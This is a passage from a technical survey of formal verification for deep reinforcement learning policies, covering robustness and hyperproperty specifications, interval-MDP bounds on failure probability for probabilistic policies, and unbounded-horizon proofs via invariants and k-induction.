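The tool ProVe cuts the input region into boxes and computes interval bounds on every logit in each box. If the forbidden action's upper bound lies below another action's lower bound, the agent never picks the forbidden action in that box. If the forbidden action's lower bound lies above every other action's upper bound, the agent always picks it there. ProVe splits the remaining boxes in half and repeats, down to a limit such as the sensor's precision.

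Corsi and colleagues tested six networks for aircraft collision avoidance, all of which had earned the maximum reward, against two rules: never turn left if an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right if one is close on the right. They estimated collisions by comparing the networks' choices with the correct actions in a data set of dangerous encounters.

| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
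|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

A network that satisfied all 15 standard rules for this task had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, only slightly lower than the rate in the last row. The table is good evidence that reward can fail to reflect large differences in safety. It is less certain that violation rates predict collisions in general, because the table covers only six networks on one task and includes no simulated flights.

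Corsi and colleagues also call the violation rate an upper bound on the real probability of failure. They support this with a plot from CartPole, in which the agent rarely visits the violating states. The bound doesn't hold in general, because the rate measures the volume of the violating states, not how often the agent visits them. Suppose a pendulum policy breaks a rule only when the pole is almost upright, in 1% of the range of angles. The violation rate is 1%, but a good policy keeps the pole almost upright nearly all the time, so it would break the rule far more often than that.

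### When the observation changes slightly

For a deterministic policy, robustness to sensor errors usually means that the action does not change: μ(x′) = μ(x) for every x′ within ε of x. A probabilistic policy fails this test even with perfect sensors. If the toy pendulum policy from the first section is given the state (0.3, 0.2) twice, the two actions it draws differ with probability 0.53.

The requirement has to apply to the distribution of actions instead. The standard measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are is the total variation distance,

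D_TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|.

The total variation distance between two action distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. For the toy policy, the distance between the distributions at (0.3, 0.2) and (0, 0) is ½(0.30 + 0.19 + 0.10), or about 0.30.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses this distance in a model where an attacker replaces the observation of state s with some ŝ from a permitted set B(s), while the environment carries on from the true state. The corresponding robustness property is

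D_TV(π(s), π(ŝ)) ≤ d for every state s and every ŝ in B(s).

Such a bound also limits the damage over a whole run. One can couple an attacked agent with an unattacked one by having them share random draws, so that from the same state they choose different actions with probability at most d. Their runs are then identical for k steps with probability at least (1 − d)^k, so the attack can raise the failure probability over those steps by at most 1 − (1 − d)^k, which is 0.059 for d = 0.01 and k = 6.

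Limiting how much an attack can change a policy's action distribution gives only a weak guarantee about return over long runs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves that an attack lowers expected return by at most αd. Here d is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions with and without the attack, and α is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest absolute reward R. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800R. No two returns can differ by more than 200R, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.01. A small d also doesn't imply that the policy performs well without an attack, since a policy that ignores its observations has d = 0.

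### Worst-case value against an opponent

An opponent leaves the agent's sensors alone and acts in the environment. The property here is a lower bound on the agent's expected return, whatever strategy σ the opponent uses:

min_σ V(π, σ) ≥ v.

In matching pennies, an agent that shows heads with probability 0.6 has a worst-case payoff of −0.2 per round. The policy's exploitability, which a later section covers, is how far this worst case falls below the value of the game. Unlike "the action does not change", a bound on the worst-case payoff needs no rewording for probabilistic policies.

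An agent with a high worst-case value doesn't necessarily exploit weak opponents. In matching pennies, flipping a fair coin gives the best guarantee, but it earns nothing on average even against a player who always shows heads. The worst-case value is also an average over outcomes, so if some outcomes are unacceptable, the designer should also bound the probability of failure against the worst opponent.

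### Properties that compare two inputs

A single input can prove that a policy breaks a step-wise rule, but proving a violation of some other properties takes more than one input. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use the term hyperproperty for a condition on several inputs and their outputs taken together.

Robustness can be local or global. Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input whose expected output is known, so any nearby input with a different output is a counterexample. Global robustness concerns every input in the domain. There is no reference output, so a counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs are too far apart.

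Boetius and Leue point out that the strictest form of global robustness is useless. It requires any two inputs within ε of each other to lead to the same action. Because a chain of such small steps connects every input to every other, the policy must take the same action everywhere. They describe two ways to avoid this. The specification can tolerate small changes in the scores, or the network can have an extra output that marks an input as "not robust here".

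A probabilistic policy can shift its probabilities gradually from one action to another, but there is a limit to how gradual the shift can be. Suppose the policy almost certainly pushes left in one state and almost certainly pushes right in another at distance L. About L/ε steps of size ε connect the two states, and the changes in the action distribution along the way must add up to a total variation of nearly 1. At least one step must therefore change the distribution by about ε/L, so no verifier can prove a d much smaller than that.

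Monotonicity is a hyperproperty too. A deterministic policy with numerical actions is monotonically increasing in input i if

μ(x′) ≥ μ(x) whenever x′ equals x except that x′_i ≥ x_i.

For example, a video player should not pick a lower bitrate when the network is faster and all other conditions are the same. Choosing 1,200 kilobits per second (kbps) violates this property only if the player would choose a higher bitrate on a slower connection under the same conditions. The property doesn't limit how much the bitrate may change.

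For a probabilistic policy, one could require that the expected action doesn't fall, but this can allow a bad change. Suppose the player always picks 1,850 kbps on the slower connection, and on the faster one picks 300 or 4,300 with equal probability. The average rises to 2,300, yet the viewer now gets the lowest quality half the time. A stricter requirement, called stochastic dominance, is that for every level c, the probability of choosing at least c does not fall.

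Equivariance, π(g·s)(g·a) = π(s)(a), relates the policy's output in a state to its output in the transformed state. If a policy pushes left with probability 0.63, we can tell whether this is symmetric only by checking whether it pushes right with the same probability in the mirror-image state. A verifier can search over single states, because g determines each state's partner, but it has to evaluate the network on both, usually by joining two copies of the network into one, as a later section explains. The definition concerns probabilities, so it applies to probabilistic policies unchanged, and a tolerant version allows a total variation distance of up to δ between π(g·s) and the mirrored π(s). A policy can be equivariant and still perform badly, for example by choosing actions uniformly at random or by making the same mistake on both sides.

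### A test on three networking systems

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, tested how well existing verifiers cope with such comparisons. Earlier work on networking agents had checked small neighbourhoods of inputs that an expert picked by hand. Their tool, diffRL, lets both inputs vary over broad ranges. Its properties, which they call symbolic, have the form

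f(μ(x), μ(x + s)) ≤ d for every input x in X and every permitted change s.

For robustness, f is the absolute difference between the two actions. For an increasing policy, f is μ(x) − μ(x + s), so d limits how far the action may fall.

For policies with a finite set of actions, diffRL turns each property into one query for every forbidden pair of actions, i and j. Each query checks whether there are any x and s for which the policy chooses action i at x and action j at x + s. If no such x and s exist for any forbidden pair, the property holds. Three kinds of verifier processed the queries, with a limit of ten minutes each: Marabou, alpha-beta-CROWN and a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear goal under linear constraints with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

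| System | What it controls | Inputs | Actions | Queries per monotonicity property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Video bitrate | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| CMARS | Radio capacity for a group of users | 19 | 15 or 30 | 28 or 105 |
| Aurora | Sending rate of a connection | 9 | Continuous | No split into pairs |

The tolerances were generous. For Pensieve, the changes s were at most 0.01, and a violation meant that the bitrate moved by three or more of its six levels. (The text of the study says "more than" the tolerance, but the numbers of queries only fit "at least".)

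The verifiers settled most of the Pensieve queries when each input covered 60% or 80% of its range, but timed out much more often on the full range. Violations became rarer as training progressed, but a few remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training. A proof therefore applies only to the version of the network the verifier checked. Zangooei and colleagues also compared two sizes of network that earned nearly the same reward. The smaller one, with about 27,000 parameters instead of 103,000, left roughly 45% fewer queries unresolved.

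The most alarming counterexample came from CMARS. In a lightly loaded network, the policy assigned 3 of the 30 available units of radio capacity to a group of users. When the inputs changed by just 0.001, it assigned 29. A tester trying hand-picked situations would probably miss this pair of inputs.

For Aurora, all the verifiers proved all three properties with each of the nine inputs limited to 70% of its range, which covers about 4% of the input space by volume (0.7⁹). On the full range, only the MILP solver finished, and it found a violation of every property. How much this matters depends on how often real connections produce inputs near the edges of their ranges.

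Aurora is also the only one of the three that the study treats as probabilistic. Its network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, from which the agent draws its action. Positive actions raise the sending rate and negative ones lower it. Zangooei and colleagues count a violation if a small change moves the mean from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. When the means are exactly 0.25 and −0.25, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.38. The study's formula then gives a probability of 0.48 that a draw from the original distribution is positive and a draw from the changed one is negative, although the figure in its text is about 40%. Two draws from the original distribution would be positive and then negative with probability 0.21.

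No single verifier was best throughout. On the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the settled queries could be settled by only one of two verifiers. Marabou couldn't process Pensieve's architecture, and the study used a version of Aurora retrained with ReLU neurons because many verifiers can't handle the original activation function. diffRL doesn't support softmax, so the results for Pensieve and CMARS hold only if the agent always takes the highest-scoring action. Zangooei and colleagues report that deployed networking agents mostly do this.

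### Who decides that a property is right?

A verifier can only show that a policy satisfies a formula. People must judge whether the formula expresses what they want, and choose the failure states, the horizon and the acceptable probability of failure. In diffRL, networking experts choose the properties. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that software could propose candidates by looking for inputs that consistently push the agent's decisions in one direction. An expert would still have to approve them, because a rule extracted from an agent's behaviour may reproduce its flaws.

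Even plausible rules can be wrong. One example is "never push right while the pole leans right", applied where θ is between 0 and 0.3 and ω is between −0.3 and 0.3. If the toy pendulum policy always takes its most probable action, it breaks this rule in a quarter of the region. In every state where it does so, the pole is swinging back to the left so quickly that pushing right is a sensible way to brake it. Retraining the policy to obey the rule would probably make the policy worse.

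Monotonicity can go wrong in a similar way when the inputs include a history. Pensieve's inputs include its last eight measurements of network speed. If an old measurement goes up while the recent ones stay the same, the connection appears to be slowing down, and a lower bitrate may be reasonable. Zangooei and colleagues therefore let the user exclude from X histories with certain trends.

Equivariance is the wrong requirement when the real system is asymmetric, so the designer should first check that the transformation is a symmetry of the environment. Suppose a steady draught pushes the pole to the right. When the pole is upright, an equivariant policy has to push left and right equally often, although only a push to the left counters the draught. A verifier would correctly report that a sensible policy isn't equivariant, and the designer should not try to fix the policy.

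If the agent can measure the draught w, adding it to the state solves the problem. The transformation then reverses the draught as well, and the condition becomes

π(−θ, −ω, −w)(right) = π(θ, ω, w)(left).

This requires the policy to mirror its behaviour only when the wind is mirrored too. The same approach works for a robot with one weak motor, if the state includes the strengths of both motors and g swaps them. If the agent can't observe the cause of the asymmetry, the designer has to drop the requirement or limit it to states where the asymmetry has little effect.

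Sometimes the asymmetry is a convention. The international rules of the air require two pilots who meet head-on to both turn right. Both turning left would work equally well, since the physics is close to symmetric. But if each aircraft has a mirror-symmetric policy and has to turn, it picks left or right with equal probability, and half the time the two end up on the same side. This never happens if both follow the convention, so a policy that follows it is safer even though it fails the symmetry check.

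## How is the failure probability of a probabilistic policy bounded?

If the environment is deterministic, a program can calculate the exact failure probability from a single starting state. The pendulum agent has three actions, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences of six actions. The program follows each sequence, multiplies the probabilities the network assigns to its actions, and adds up the products for the sequences that lead to failure. But the property has to hold from every permitted starting state, and there are infinitely many.

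Bacci and Parker therefore compute a single upper bound for a whole region of starting states. They group the states into finitely many sets, bound the probability of each action within each set, and calculate the highest failure probability that these bounds allow. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) describes the same method at greater length.

### Grouping the states

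Write E(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The policy and the environment together form a Markov process, a system whose next state depends only on the current state and on chance. The probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ π(s)(a), summed over the actions a with E(s, a) = s′.

The pendulum therefore has at most three possible next states at each step, one for each action.

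An abstract state ŝ is a set of concrete states that the verifier treats as a single state. Bacci and Parker represent these sets as template polyhedra, whose flat sides face in directions fixed in advance. Each direction δ has a limit c, and the polyhedron contains the states s that satisfy δ·s ≤ c for every direction. If the directions are parallel to the variables' axes, the polyhedra are rectangles. Octagons also limit the sum and the difference of each pair of variables.

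The shape used to enclose a set of states can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a car drives exactly 10 metres behind another, whose position is between 40 and 50 metres. The rear car is then between 30 and 40 metres. The smallest rectangle around these states also contains the state in which both cars are at 40 metres, which is a crash. An octagon excludes this state because it can also constrain the difference between the two positions, requiring the front car to be exactly 10 metres ahead.

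For an action a, the verifier computes a set Ê(ŝ, a) that contains the next state E(s, a) for every state s in the abstract state ŝ. It bounds this set by maximising δ·E(s, a) over ŝ for each direction δ. The pendulum's equations of motion are nonlinear, so for that system the verifier divides ŝ into small boxes and bounds each box's next states with interval arithmetic. If a set contains any failure state, the verifier counts the whole set as failed.

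### When the probabilities are known

Bacci and Parker used a simpler version of this approach, called MOSAIC, in their 2020 work on deterministic policies and faulty hardware. In the experiments, the hardware executes each action twice with probability 0.2. The verifier splits each abstract state to find pieces in which the network always picks the same action. Each piece then has two possible successors, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The result is an ordinary finite MDP, and the model checker PRISM can calculate its highest failure probability.

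For a pendulum, Bacci reports about 160,000 abstract states and roughly 50 minutes of running time for seven steps. For a pole on a cart, he reports about 75,000 states and 30 minutes. Runs with longer horizons timed out on the pendulum. On the cart, the bound on the failure probability was close to 0 for most of the starting region, but it reached up to 0.33 in a few parts.

MOSAIC can improve its bounds after the first pass. It splits the starting regions that it hasn't yet shown to be safe and rebuilds the model from the smaller regions. After 50 such refinements, the pendulum model had about 225,000 states and the verifier had proved a larger area safe. Part of the pendulum's starting region had a bound of zero. Because the policy is deterministic, this means that the agent's choices never lead to failure within seven steps from there, with or without faults.

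A softmax policy's action probabilities change continuously with the state, so even a tiny abstract state usually contains many different action distributions. Bacci and Parker's later method therefore gives each action an interval of probabilities rather than a single value.

### From the network to probability intervals

The verifier first bounds the logits with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which can describe a ReLU neuron exactly. Let y be the weighted sum that enters the neuron and h its output. Let t be an extra variable that can only be 0 or 1, and M a number larger than any value the neurons can take. The constraints are

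0 ≤ h − y ≤ M·t and 0 ≤ h ≤ M·(1 − t).

If t = 0, then h = y and y can't be negative. If t = 1, then h = 0 and y can't be positive. In both cases, h = ReLU(y) = max(y, 0).

The solver receives these constraints for every neuron, along with the inequalities that define the abstract state. It then finds the highest and lowest values of each logit, which takes two optimisations per action, or six for the pendulum. For the toy policy in the first section, it finds the true minimum of the "do nothing" logit, −0.4, where interval arithmetic gave −0.7.

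The bounds are valid only if M is large enough. If M is too small, the constraints exclude some of the network's real behaviour and the bounds may be wrong. For a closely related encoding, Bacci says that M can be derived from the reachable range of values or found by experiment. A value found by experiment weakens the proof because it may be too small. The solver, Gurobi, also works with rounded numbers and small tolerances rather than exact arithmetic.

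A linear solver can't handle softmax, but an action's probability always rises with its own logit and falls as any other logit rises. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values of a logit. The probability of action a is then at most

e^(u_a) / (e^(u_a) + Σ e^(l_b)), summed over the other actions b.

Swapping l and u gives the lower bound.

For example, a car's policy may choose between braking and accelerating. In some abstract state, the logit for braking lies in [1.0, 1.4] and the logit for accelerating in [−0.2, 0.3]. The probability of accelerating is then between 1/(1 + e^1.6) ≈ 0.168 and 1/(1 + e^0.7) ≈ 0.332, so the probability of braking lies in [0.668, 0.832].

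These intervals can be wider than necessary because the solver bounds each logit separately. Suppose the logit for accelerating ranges over [−0.2, 0.2] and the logit for braking is always exactly 1.2 higher. The true probability of accelerating is then 0.23 everywhere, but the formula gives [0.168, 0.310]. With only two actions, the solver could avoid this extra width by optimising the difference between the logits, which alone determines the probability.

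Bacci and Parker's paper and the thesis both print a different formula for the upper bound, with 1 − l_b in place of l_b, the lowest value of each other logit. This must be a mistake, because the printed formula can give a number too low to be an upper bound. In the car example it gives 0.574, which is higher than necessary but still a valid upper bound. Subtracting 1 from both logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so accelerating can still have a probability of 0.332, but the printed formula then gives 0.154. The published results are unaffected if the error is only in the text, but unreliable if the software uses the same formula.

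### Splitting sets that are too mixed

A large abstract state may contain some states where the policy almost always brakes and others where it almost always accelerates. The intervals bounding the probabilities of these actions are then close to [0, 1] and give almost no information. Bacci and Parker therefore set a maximum width φ and split an abstract state if any action's interval is wider than φ.

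To choose where to cut, the program draws random states from the set and computes the network's action probabilities for them. It then sorts the states along each template direction and considers every possible cut. States before the cut get the label Y = 1, and states after it get Y = 0. The program picks the cut with the lowest cross-entropy,

H = −(1/n) Σ [Y_i ln p_i + (1 − Y_i) ln(1 − p_i)],

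where n is the number of sampled states and p_i is the action's probability in state i, rescaled so that the sampled values run from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy is low if the probabilities are high on one side of the cut and low on the other.

For example, suppose four sampled states, ordered along one direction, have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 (not rescaled, for simplicity). A cut in the middle has a cross-entropy of 0.16, and a cut after the first or third state has 0.51. Along another direction, the order is 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, and the best cut has a cross-entropy of 0.51. The program therefore chooses the middle cut along the first direction, which separates the high probabilities from the low ones.

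Bacci adds two corrections. The first gives rare probabilities more weight than common ones, so that a few unusual states can still influence the cut. The second sets a minimum thickness for each slice, because the program would otherwise sometimes cut very thin slices and create far too many abstract states.

An unlucky sample can lead to a poor cut and waste time, but it can't make the final bound wrong. Before the program accepts a piece, it computes the piece's intervals with MILP, which covers all the states in the piece, not just the sampled ones.

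A small φ doesn't guarantee an accurate result over several steps, because the range of a path's probability can widen with each step. If each interval is narrower than φ, the range for a path of k steps never exceeds k times φ. Bacci claims that this range is narrower than φᵏ, but that isn't true in general. In the car example, the probability of braking lies in [0.668, 0.832], an interval of width 0.164. The probability of braking twice in a row lies in [0.446, 0.692], which has a width of 0.246, whereas 0.164² is 0.027.

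### Calculating the worst case

The abstract states and their probability intervals form an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). The IMDP does not specify which piece of an abstract state the agent is in or which probabilities within the intervals apply. The verifier computes an upper bound by maximizing the failure probability over both, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one.

Let V_k(ŝ) be the resulting bound on failure within k steps from ŝ. It is 1 if ŝ counts as failed, and 0 if ŝ doesn't count as failed and k is 0. Otherwise,

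V_k(ŝ) = max Σ_a p(a) · V_{k−1}(Ê(ŝ_j, a)),

where the maximum covers every piece ŝ_j of ŝ and every permitted set of probabilities p. The name for this calculation is robust value iteration. It starts with a horizon of zero and adds one step at a time.

Finding the worst probabilities is easy. Each action's probability starts at its lower bound. The remaining probability goes to the most dangerous action until that action's probability reaches its upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. Here is an example with the pendulum's three actions and invented numbers.

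| Action | Permitted probability | Failure bound after the action | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Push right | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. Pushing left can take 0.3 of this, and doing nothing takes the remaining 0.1. The failure bound is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28.

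In the car example, suppose that accelerating always causes a crash and that braking always leads back to the same abstract state. The one-step bound is 0.332. For two steps, the worst case is a crash with probability 0.332 on the first step, or braking with probability 0.668 followed by a crash with probability 0.332:

0.332 + 0.668 × 0.332 ≈ 0.55.

For seven steps, the bound is 0.94. These numbers are calculated as if the car were in the most dangerous part of the abstract state at every step. If the policy accelerated with probability 0.2 in every state the car visits, the true two-step probability would be 0.36.

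Splitting the abstract state can bring the bound closer to the true failure probability. Suppose the probability of accelerating is at most 0.24 in the safer piece and at most 0.332 in the more dangerous one, and that braking always leads to the safer piece. The two-step bound from the more dangerous piece is then 0.332 + 0.668 × 0.24, or about 0.49. If braking could lead back to the more dangerous piece, the bound would still be about 0.55.

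### Why the bound is valid

If a concrete state s belongs to an abstract state ŝ, then the probability of failure within k steps from s is at most V_k(ŝ). The proof is by induction on k.

If ŝ counts as failed, V_k(ŝ) is 1 and the claim holds for every k. Otherwise, s isn't a failure state, so the probability of failure within zero steps is 0 and the claim holds for k = 0.

Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps and that ŝ doesn't count as failed. Take the piece ŝ_j that contains s. The policy's own probabilities π(s)(a) lie within the intervals for this piece, and they add up to one. They are therefore among the permitted choices, and since V_k(ŝ) is the maximum over all such choices,

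V_k(ŝ) ≥ Σ_a π(s)(a) · V_{k−1}(Ê(ŝ_j, a)).

The next state E(s, a) belongs to Ê(ŝ_j, a). By the claim for k − 1 steps, each V_{k−1}(Ê(ŝ_j, a)) is at least the probability of failure within k − 1 steps from E(s, a). The right-hand side is therefore at least the average of these failure probabilities, weighted by the policy's probabilities. By definition, this average is the probability of failure within k steps from s, which completes the proof.

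Bacci and Parker state the same theorem, but their printed proof has a gap, which Bacci's thesis repeats. They set every transition probability to its upper bound instead of using the policy's own probabilities. These bounds usually add up to more than one, so they aren't a permitted choice of probabilities. In the car example they add up to 0.332 + 0.832 = 1.164, and the two-step calculation gives 0.61 instead of 0.55. After four steps it gives 1.03, which can't be a probability. The proof therefore shows only that the true failure probability is below this inflated number, not that it is below the value the IMDP gives. Using the policy's own probabilities closes the gap, so the theorem is correct.

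### What the experiments found

Bacci and Parker tested the method on a bouncing ball, a car that follows another car, and the pendulum. The ball and the car had two actions each. The ball's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the other two networks had two hidden layers of 64.

The experiments also tested merging each new abstract state into a previously visited one that fully contains it. The bound remains valid because the larger abstract state includes every state in the smaller one. Merging saves time, but it can make the bound much looser.

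The larger of the ball's two starting regions covered heights from 5 to 9 metres and speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second. The horizon was 20 steps, or 2 seconds, and φ was 0.1. Bacci reports the following results for this region.

| Shape | Merging | Bound on failure | Abstract states | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | Yes | 0.63 | 1,727 | 30 |
| Octagons | Yes | 0.0 | 2,489 | 33 |
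| Rectangles | No | 0.006 | 18,890 | 91 |
| Octagons | No | 0.0 | 13,437 | 111 |

The rows in the table appear to concern the same trained policy. If they do, only the abstraction differs, and the true worst-case probability can't be higher than the lowest valid bound, so all of the 0.63 comes from over-approximation. With a smaller starting region, where the ball's speed was between −0.1 and 0, even rectangles with merging gave a bound of 0.0 after about a minute.

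Bacci attributes the 0.63 to a few very large abstract states that absorbed most of the others. When one of these touches a failure state, all of it counts as failed, including everything that merged into it. Splitting doesn't fix this, because the program splits an abstract state only if the policy's probabilities vary too much within it, and a policy can behave almost identically in a safe state and in one that is about to fail.

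A bound of 0.0 could be exactly zero or a small positive number rounded to 0.0. For a softmax policy, a failure probability of exactly zero means that no sequence of 20 actions leads to failure. That is plausible here, since a ball dropped from 5 metres takes about a second just to reach the ground, but an untrained softmax policy would then have the same bound. If the bound is instead a small positive number, it depends on the policy, but the table doesn't show how small it is.

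The car experiment used a horizon of seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. Bacci tried rectangles, octagons, and a custom shape with sides tilted to follow the boundary where the policy switches between braking and accelerating.

| Shape | φ = 0.5, merging | φ = 0.5, no merging | φ = 0.33, merging | φ = 0.33, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
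| Custom shape | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.038 |
| Running time in minutes | 29–34 | 48–64 | 60–85 | 113–176 |

All twelve bounds are for the same task. If they also share a policy and starting region, the true worst-case failure probability is at most 0.031, and at least 95% of the highest bound is over-approximation. If a designer required a failure probability of at most 0.05, only three of the twelve settings would give a bound low enough to prove it. A bound above the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous.

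In one part of the state space, the custom shape needed only 25 pieces, compared with 334 octagons or 450 rectangles, but its bounds were no better than those from octagons. With merging, its bounds were much worse, probably because the few large pieces absorbed many smaller ones. Reducing φ from 0.5 to 0.33 was more effective. For octagons without merging, this lowered the bound from 0.12 to 0.031 but increased the running time from 52 to 152 minutes.

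For the pendulum, rectangles with φ = 0.5 gave a bound of 0.057 over six steps. The calculation took 71 minutes with merging and 69 without. Octagons exceeded the three-hour limit at six steps, and rectangles exceeded it at seven. No other setting finished, so these runs can't show how far 0.057 is above the true worst-case failure probability. Calculating the exact failure probability from a few hundred sampled starting states would help, because the highest value would be a lower bound on the worst case. Each starting state requires checking only 729 action sequences.

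### Where the method stops working

The short horizons are the most obvious limitation. If one car approaches another at 8 metres per second, the gap shrinks by less than 6 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a seven-step guarantee covers only crashes that are about to happen. The number of action sequences also grows exponentially with the horizon, reaching about a million after 20 steps with two actions, or after six steps with ten. Merging and large abstract states keep the model smaller than this but loosen the bounds.

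Bacci suggests splitting an abstract state if its upper and lower bounds on the failure probability are far apart, so that the program concentrates its computation near dangerous states. The program could also choose the template directions automatically and remove partial overlaps between abstract states. A valid lower bound would need a different rule for failure, under which a set counts as failed only if every state in it is a failure state.

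Another limitation of Bacci and Parker's methods, according to Gross and Spieker, is that they don't scale well to policies with many layers and neurons. Gross and Spieker's own method uses the network only to compute action probabilities for individual states, so the network's size hardly matters. The method starts from a given state, follows every action with a positive probability and builds the model from the states it reaches. This works for small games with finitely many states, but it doesn't cover a continuous region of starting states.

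*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), considers the same kind of policy but trains it differently. In earlier work on deterministic policies, abstract training means giving the network the abstract state as input instead of the exact state. The network then behaves identically throughout each abstract state, so the verifier doesn't have to bound how the policy varies within it. But the designer has to train the policy this way from the start, so the approach can't verify an existing network trained on exact states.

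Bacci and Parker also need the environment's equations, and they assume that each action has exactly one result. Other researchers build IMDPs for environments with random noise. For linear systems, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) estimates the probability intervals from sampled data, so the intervals are correct only with some probability. For nonlinear systems, it derives them from a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to another. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also uses an IMDP for noisy systems, but it constructs a policy that reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states with at least a required probability, rather than checking a network that is already trained.

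*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) distils a trained policy into a simpler one that runs on a small, finite model of the environment. Standard algorithms can then calculate how often the agent fails before the end of an episode. The experiments include tasks beyond the three that Bacci and Parker used, such as landing a spacecraft. However, the result is for the distilled policy, and it applies to the real environment only as far as the learned model is accurate.

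Long horizons remain difficult across the field. Marzari and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that over-approximation grows with the horizon and that splitting the state space to counteract it limits scalability. Only three entries in their overview of verification tools cover more than one step.

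## How can a guarantee last beyond a few steps?

Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.0001 at every step, whatever happened before. Over 10,000 steps, which take about 17 minutes at ten decisions per second, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Keeping that chance below 1% over the same period would require a risk of about one in a million per step, and even that agent would almost certainly fail if it ran for long enough.

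Let r_t be the probability of failing at step t after surviving until then. The chance of never failing is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, which stays above zero only if the sum of the r_t is finite. For example, the risks 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on add up to 0.01. A fixed policy has the same risk whenever it returns to the same state, so its risk can shrink like this only if it keeps moving to safer states. The sum is also finite if the agent stays in a region where failure is impossible, or if the run ends when it reaches a goal. The doorway robots have the same risk of colliding in each round, but their total risk is limited because the encounter ends once one gets through.

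### Regions the agent never leaves

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every permitted start state and no failure state, and in which the policy's action from any state leads to another state in the set. An agent that starts in the set therefore never fails. Checking these conditions requires reasoning about only one step at a time, but the verifier first has to find a suitable set.

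In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) search for a guarantee that holds for any number of steps by over-approximating the states the agent can reach at each step. X₀ is the set of starting states, and each X_{t+1} is a union of polyhedra that contains every state reachable in one step from X_t. The search succeeds when some X_k lies within the union of X₀ to X_{k−1} and this union contains no failure state. If the union contains a failure state, the result is inconclusive, because the over-approximation may have added that state. The search may also never end.

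In one of their tasks, an agent follows a car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. As in the earlier example of two cars, rectangles soon include a crash and octagons don't. But octagons also record the cars' distance along the road, which grows at every step, so the sets never repeat. A custom shape that records the gap between the cars and their speeds but leaves out absolute position solves both problems.

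The networks always take the action with the highest score. Each had a time limit of five minutes.

| Task | Networks proved safe | Average steps until the sets repeated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball (rectangles) | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Car, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Car, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| CartPole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
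| CartPole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The table shows that the method found no safety proof for 17 of the car agents with sensor errors. Those agents may still be safe, so the table doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' claim that only a small fraction remain safe. The successful proofs are strong because they cover unlimited time and every sequence of sensor errors within the limit, however unlikely.

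### Checking k steps from any state

Some proofs become easier with k-induction, in which the verifier considers k steps together. Suppose state A leads back to itself, C leads to B, B leads to failure, and nothing leads to C. Every run starts in A. The set of all safe states isn't an invariant, because B leads to failure. But with k = 3, the proof works. Three safe states in a row can never come just before a failure, since the last two would have to be C and B, and nothing leads to C. If the first three states of every run are also safe, no run ever fails.

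*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, which searches for violations within k steps of a starting state by giving a network verifier k linked copies of the policy's network. This search can find violations but can't rule out later ones. To rule those out, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between the bounded search and k-induction, raising k until it finds a violation, proves there are none, or runs out of time.

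To prove that a good event keeps happening, whiRL 2.0 shows that k states in a row without it are impossible. Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora, a sending-rate controller, eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent and lowers it if they stay poor. The first proof took a few seconds with k = 2, but the second took about four and a half hours with k = 5, even though Aurora's neural network has only 48 hidden neurons. They also proved that the video player Pensieve lowers its resolution before the end of a download under poor conditions. That proof took about 20 minutes with k = 1 and assumed that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

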